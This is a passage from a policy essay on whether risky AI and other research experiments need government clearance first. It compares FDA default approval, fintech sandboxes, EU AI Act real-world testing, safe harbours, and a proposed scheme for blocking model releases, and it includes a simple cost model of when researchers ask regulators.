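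Review times had little to do with how novel the technology was. Reviews were slow because the company did not know what evidence to send and the FDA did not know how to assess it. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, an account of a talk by Stern, reports that after the agency published guidance on nine kinds of device, later applicants got approval about 40% faster, or 6.1 months sooner. Companies short of money also avoided going first, and their share of first applicants was 25% to 52% lower than their share of later ones. The data cover only devices that reached the market, so they leave out companies that looked at the process and gave up.

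Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for some medical devices. Companies, especially small and inexperienced ones, developed more and better devices, and severe adverse events did not increase. For those devices, review before sale seems to have held back innovation considerably while adding little to safety. But regulators tend to relax rules for things they understand, and patients injured by a device can sue. Neither condition holds for an experiment whose worst outcome nobody has seen.

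Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set up the first regulatory sandbox, a voluntary scheme for companies trying out new financial products. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, matched 46 start-ups in the scheme with 46 similar ones outside it. Those in the scheme averaged about 22 employees, compared with 11 for the others. In a smaller matched group, start-ups in the scheme were also more likely to raise money in any given quarter. But they did no better after entering than before, so the FCA probably picked stronger companies rather than making them stronger.

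Other companies seem to have gained instead. After a start-up entered the sandbox, more new companies appeared in the same line of business two or three quarters later, and more of them raised money after a year. They may have learned what the regulator would accept without having to ask it themselves. The evidence is thin, because the effect showed up in only a few of the quarters tested, and the FCA may have admitted companies from lines of business that were about to grow anyway.

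Each study can detect only some of the four kinds of chilling effect:

| Study | Work dropped | Work delayed | Work moved | Work hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | Yes, but mixed with hidden work | Yes | No | Yes, but mixed with dropped work |
| Dias and colleagues | Partly, as scientists leaving the field | Partly, as higher cost | Partly, as fewer foreign co-authors | No |
| Stern | Indirectly, as poorer companies not going first | Yes | No | No |
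| Hellmann and colleagues | Indirectly, as new companies appearing | No | No | No |

The gap in the last column matters most for AI, because a company that stopped publishing after hearing of a new rule would look the same in data like these as one that had lost interest.

### When does it pay to ask?

A small model helps show why a sensible researcher might not ask first. The numbers are invented, and only the comparisons between them are meaningful. Let V be what the work is worth to the researcher, D what they lose by waiting for an answer, and q the chance of a refusal. Let p be the chance that officials later punish a researcher who went ahead without asking, and L the researcher's loss if they do.

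A researcher who asks expects (1 − q)(V − D), because a refusal leaves nothing and an approval comes late. A researcher who stays silent expects V − pL. Asking is therefore the better choice when

pL > qV + (1 − q)D

The left side is the expected punishment for not asking, and the right side is the expected loss from asking. With V at 100, D at 20, q at 0.3 and L at 500, the right side is 30 + 14 = 44, so asking is the better choice only if the chance of punishment is above 44/500, or 8.8%. A deadline with default approval might cut D to 5 and q to 0.1, which would lower the threshold to 2.9%.

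| Scheme (V = 100, L = 500) | D | q | Asking pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow review, frequent refusals | 20 | 0.3 | 8.8% |
| Deadline only | 5 | 0.3 | 6.7% |
| Fewer refusals only | 20 | 0.1 | 5.6% |
| Deadline and default approval | 5 | 0.1 | 2.9% |
| Slow review, and a refusal costs an extra 50 | 20 | 0.3 | 11.8% |
| Slow review, and a 2% risk that officials punish approved work | 20 | 0.3 | 10.2% |

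In this example, cutting refusals helps the researcher more than cutting delay does. That is a safety concern, because the easiest way to refuse less often is to read applications less carefully, as the FAA did once it began approving drone exemptions from a template. The model counts only the researcher's interests, but the public wants officials to refuse dangerous experiments. A low q is therefore good for the public only if most proposals are harmless.

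Real refusal rates vary widely. Of 254 applications to test plant-based medicines in cancer care, 26% were put on hold by the FDA or withdrawn by the companies, according to *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management*. That is close to the 0.3 in the model, though a hold is often temporary, so the true loss is smaller. The FCA accepted only 172 of the 629 applications to its sandbox up to the end of 2023, according to its reply to a freedom-of-information request (FCA, 2026). But a rejected company can still apply for authorisation in the ordinary way.

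The model predicts that people won't ask regulators first when punishment is unlikely. Interviewees in *Stuck in translation*, a study of digital health, did report this behavior, saying that many innovators launch products without contacting them. The head of one start-up had been hearing from other start-ups that it was best to avoid heavily regulated routes.

A government can discourage researchers from going ahead without asking by raising p or L, and the 2026 pathogen policy does this with signed statements and the threat of triple damages. With the numbers above, going ahead without asking stops being worthwhile once p passes 20%. The researcher then asks if someone can answer before the work loses its value, and otherwise gives up. Heavier penalties therefore lead to more applications where asking is easy and more abandoned projects where it is slow or impossible. It was slow or impossible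 for the scientists whose tuberculosis projects NIH suspended in 2025.

The basic model ignores the fact that a researcher who is refused can no longer plead ignorance, as Bernstein found. If a refusal therefore adds 50 to the researcher's losses, the threshold rises from 8.8% to 11.8%. The threshold also rises if an approval does not bind the rest of the government. Even a 2% chance of a reversal like the one over Fable raises it to 10.2%.

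The model also assumes a single researcher. Suppose instead that ten laboratories are planning the same kind of experiment and any official answer becomes public. A laboratory that lets another one ask gets the answer without the delay, so it gains whenever pL is greater than qV, which happens when p is above 6%. Between 6% and 8.8%, every laboratory wants an answer but none wants to request it. Below 6%, they would all prefer that nobody asked, since a refusal would stop the whole field. Stern's slow first applicants and the British start-ups that profited from someone else's sandbox fit this pattern fairly well.

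A regulator can avoid this by publishing guidance on a class of experiment before anyone applies, so that no single laboratory has to bear the burden of getting an answer. It could also handle the first application of each kind faster than later ones, whereas the FDA's device reviewers took longer over the first.

### Thirty days for a drug trial

The best-tested form of default approval is the American one for drug trials, which may begin after 30 days unless the FDA orders a hold. The deadline works because of the rules on when the FDA can do so. According to eCFR, it may hold a first trial in people if the volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the doctors are not qualified, if the brochure describing the drug to them is misleading, or if the application contains too little information to judge the risk. A company therefore cannot submit a vague proposal and wait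 out the 30 days. The agency can also hold later and larger trials if their design plainly cannot answer the question.

The FDA's rules separate advice from orders. A company can ask the FDA whether a trial is well designed, and the FDA can comment at any time, but the company may ignore the comments unless a hold comes with them. This is useful because the company knows whether it has to comply, whereas a scientist who asks the NSA or the Commerce Department an informal question may not know whether the reply is an opinion or a command.

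The FDA stays involved after approval by silence. The company has 15 days to report a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, and seven days if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. The agency can also stop a trial that is already running. Much of the protection comes from these later checks, which makes it easier to accept a quick decision at the start.

Companies have complained that a hold takes effect before they can argue against it. One proposal would have delayed a hold until the company had used up its appeals, unless the safety or rights of patients were at stake. In *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the FDA defended its procedure by pointing out how little time reviewers have to decide whether a study should begin. Immediate holds are a drawback of default approval for the applicant, because a regulator that loses its power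 after 30 days will want to be able to stop a study before debating it.

An AI version could borrow most of this, but reviewers would have less evidence, and the harm could reach more people. Drug reviewers can compare a new application with thousands of old ones, and they see results from animal tests before anyone gives the drug to a person. Nobody has an equivalent record for, say, letting a model improve its own training methods. A first drug trial also exposes only a few dozen volunteers, who have agreed to it, whereas a stolen model or a published method of attack can harm people who never heard of the experiment. Default approval is safest when the first step is small, and a developer can often arrange that by starting with a weaker model or a toy version of the problem.

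### Europe's tests in the real world

The EU AI Act also allows some tests on the public to go ahead by default. Before a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that sorts job applications, goes on sale, a company may test it on people outside a laboratory, but Article 60 requires the company to send a plan to the national authority first. If the authority has not answered within 30 days, the company may begin, unless national law requires explicit approval. A test can last up to six months and be extended once for up to six more, and participants must normally give informed consent.

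This is close to the American drug rule, and both apply because participants could be hurt. It does not cover the experiments that worry security officials, because the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. A company that trains a code-breaking model inside its own building therefore needs no clearance from a national authority. The Act's sandboxes are voluntary.

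Europe in effect requires permission for AI experiments with human subjects and lets developers decide on the rest. This is sensible for most AI research. It would be a poor rule for gene splicing or bird flu experiments, where the danger was mainly to people outside the laboratory, and some AI experiments are more like those than like a test of hiring software.

### Answers that reach more than one researcher

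A safe harbour is the least burdensome arrangement for the person who would otherwise have to ask. In the model, it brings p close to zero for anyone who stays within the limits, with no delay and no chance of refusal. It also solves the problem of who goes first, because the promise covers everyone from the start. Its weakness is that the regulator learns nothing. The encryption rule of January 2000 addressed this by requiring a short notice at the time of publication, and an AI safe harbour could do the same. A tester might send the government a one-page description of what the test tries to make the model do, then go ahead with the test.

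A safe harbour cannot cover work whose danger depends on the details, since nobody can write the limits in advance. Someone has to review each plan instead, which raises the question of who should see the ruling. Companies want rulings kept confidential because an application for a capability experiment would show rivals what a company was working on, and sometimes it would show a foreign spy where to look. Confidentiality also lets the first applicant keep its lead. But if every ruling stays secret, each laboratory has to ask the same question separately, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat companies alike. The unannounced refusals that VandeHei reported are an extreme example of this secrecy.

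The SEC's compromise for no-action letters, publishing requests together with its replies, would expose too much in this field. Officials could instead give a private answer at once and later publish a short summary that omits the company's name and the technical method. The summary would state the type of experiment, the reviewers' concerns and the condition that resolved them. Stern's result on guidance suggests that such summaries might save later applicants months, and they would also help those who never apply.

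Rulings need an appeal and an end date. In the wartime patent programme, any one of four agencies could trigger a secrecy order by recommending it, but all four had to agree before the Patent Office could lift it, a process that took two to six months. Gross quotes an official who admitted that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave an order in place. The recipient had no right of appeal. The peacetime law of 1951 improved on this by limiting orders to a year unless the agency renewed them. Officials who block an AI experiment will be tempted to play it safe too, because the press reports experiments that go wrong but not those that were never run. If a block lapsed after, say, 90 days unless someone defended it in writing, officials would at least have to reconsider it before extending it.

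Applicants must also keep the right to appeal after they are cleared, a right Fouchier lost when he received approval. A law on AI clearance could let applicants challenge the requirement to seek clearance even after they have complied with it.

### A power to block a release

Some proposals would put the decision at the point of release. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called for an independent body to license companies that build advanced models. In June 2026, the month Commerce shut down Fable, Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed scheme that would not require a licence. It would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over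 AI systems, and the automation of research that could make the other three worse.

The developer would publish its results and a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator with access to the company's best models would publish a review of that report. A government agency could then step in on any of these grounds:

- The company had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
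- The evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the outcome.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's assessment or the evaluator's found that the models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, bar the company from deploying more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic lists several ways to limit this power. The agency might have to go to court for every remedy, with temporary orders allowed only for imminent catastrophic risks. It might be forbidden to act on its own view of the danger, and developers could challenge its decisions in a fast-track review. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests that governments could begin with a lighter version and strengthen it later.

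Under these rules the June letter would have been difficult to send. Amazon's report of a jailbreak was not an independent evaluation, and a court would have wanted evidence that Fable posed a catastrophic risk even with its safeguards, given that weaker models could do the same thing. But unless Congress also limited Commerce's export powers, officials could ignore the new statute's careful procedure and use those quicker powers instead.

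The ban on acting on the agency's own assessment is the most doubtful of the limits. It protects companies from officials with a grudge, which is understandable given Anthropic's experience this year. But the best argument for government review is that people at the NSA and the nuclear weapons agency know things that no private evaluator does. Under this rule, if they found that a model could break a code in use and the evaluator had missed it, the agency could do nothing. Anthropic suggests that the government might eventually do the evaluating itself, which could avoid this problem.

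Anthropic is also proposing rules for its own industry. To its credit, its thresholds exempt small rivals, but a company that already runs such tests would find the duties easier to meet than a competitor that has just crossed the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges two weaknesses in the proposal. Developers may seek out lenient evaluators, so it suggests that officials rate evaluators and assign them at random in high-stakes cases. Dangerous models may also come to need less computing to train, in which case the threshold would miss some of them.

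Under this scheme, companies would not need permission before running an experiment. Their risk reports would cover models used only internally if these were substantially more dangerous than the ones they sell, so the government and the public would learn about them afterwards. But the remedies apply to deployment, so the codebreaking research that the NSA asked companies to pause in 2026 would have been legal at every step.

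### What counts as one experiment?

A drug application specifies a compound, a dose and a group of patients. Capability experiments, which test or increase what an AI model can do, have no such obvious unit for officials to review. A company may train one model for months, adjust it in hundreds of ways and run thousands of tests on each version. Requiring clearance for every run, with a 30-day wait each time, would halt the work. But officials who cleared a year's research from a general description would miss the important parts, as the NSA did when it approved the grant behind RSA.

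Approval would probably work best if it covered a programme of research with stated limits. A company would describe the subject, the models, the people with access and the point at which it would stop, and could then vary everything else without asking again. Otherwise approvals would soon go out of date, as Amazon's did for its drones.

Officials would also need a rule for which programmes require clearance. A list of subjects, such as attacks on codes in use or the design of more transmissible viruses, is the easiest to follow, though lists tend to grow and rarely shrink. *Trimming tiers* reports that the strictest tier of the American list of dangerous germs has changed only twice since the government created that tier, each time to add a germ, and that there are no published criteria for removing one. A threshold based on computing power is easy to measure but reveals little about a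 programme's purpose, and it could miss work that needs little computing, such as the attack on HAWK.

A list can't cover unexpected results, which are common in this work. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used codes while testing unreleased models, apparently without having set out to break anything in particular. For these cases, a stop rule like the one in EcoHealth's grant is better than clearance. An AI laboratory could agree to pause and call the government when a model first breaks a full-strength cipher, or when it first carries out some agreed step in making a pathogen. The laboratory would do its own measuring, as EcoHealth did, so the rule would need an auditor with access to the logs.

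### Who would review it, and who would gain

The case for clearance is strongest where officials know more than the company does. Codebreaking and nuclear weapons are the clearest examples, and pathogens come close. In those fields a reviewer can tell a laboratory that an experiment that looks harmless is dangerous, or that an alarming one would reveal nothing new. Government has no comparable knowledge about loss of control or AI systems that do AI research. Reviewers would mostly have to rely on the companies' own arguments, and Anthropic accepts that a mature set of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Requiring permission in these areas now would delay research without adding much expert judgement. Requiring reports instead would at least help reviewers build the experience they lack.

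Applications create a security risk, because an office that holds descriptions of every dangerous AI experiment in the country is an attractive target, and any reviewer could leak them. The companies are already targets, so the added risk depends on how much an application has to contain. Anthropic and the nuclear agency showed that two organisations can work from a list of warning signs and cooperate without exchanging secrets. An application could similarly describe an experiment's purpose and safeguards but leave out the method, which a cleared reviewer could ask to see on the company's premises.

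Opponents of any delay point to China. If rival models really are only 90 days behind, as one of Reuters' sources suggested, a 30-day wait would use up a third of the lead for any experiment that held up all other work. Most experiments don't, and a laboratory can do other things while it waits. OpenAI lost some sales during its 13-day wait over GPT-5.6, but no obvious strategic position. Repeated waits would add up, however, especially for a small company with one project. Clearance would also do nothing about experiments abroad, so it makes most sense for work whose main danger is theft or accident at home, and least for discoveries that others are bound to make soon.

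A company could also move the work abroad. Models and data are easier to move than a virology laboratory, and an American rule that covered only work done in the United States would encourage firms to run the sensitive part elsewhere. A rule for AI could instead apply to the company wherever it works, much as NIH's rules applied to Martin Cline's work abroad, though it would not cover a developer with no American business.

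The most consistent evidence in the four studies suggests that asking first is hardest for small or poor organizations. Small companies reacted most to secrecy orders, and poorer companies avoided going first with a new device. A large AI company has lawyers, cleared staff and engineers it can send to Washington for two weeks, while a university group may have only a postdoctoral researcher and a grant that is about to expire. Established companies may even welcome clearance if it slows their challengers. Gross makes the same point about wartime secrecy, which could protect a company from competing inventions.

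Exempting small organisations would remove most of that unfairness, but it would miss some of the riskiest work, because dangerous experiments no longer always need enormous computers. A small team with access to a commercial model can now attempt attacks that would once have needed a national laboratory. A free and quick service for small applicants would be fairer than an exemption, but it would need staff. In the year to March 2026 the British financial sandbox received 142 applications, up from 52 the year before, and accepted 14, though some may still have been awaiting a decision. A popular AI office would face a similar queue, and if approval were automatic after 30 days, some experiments would be approved before anyone had read the applications.
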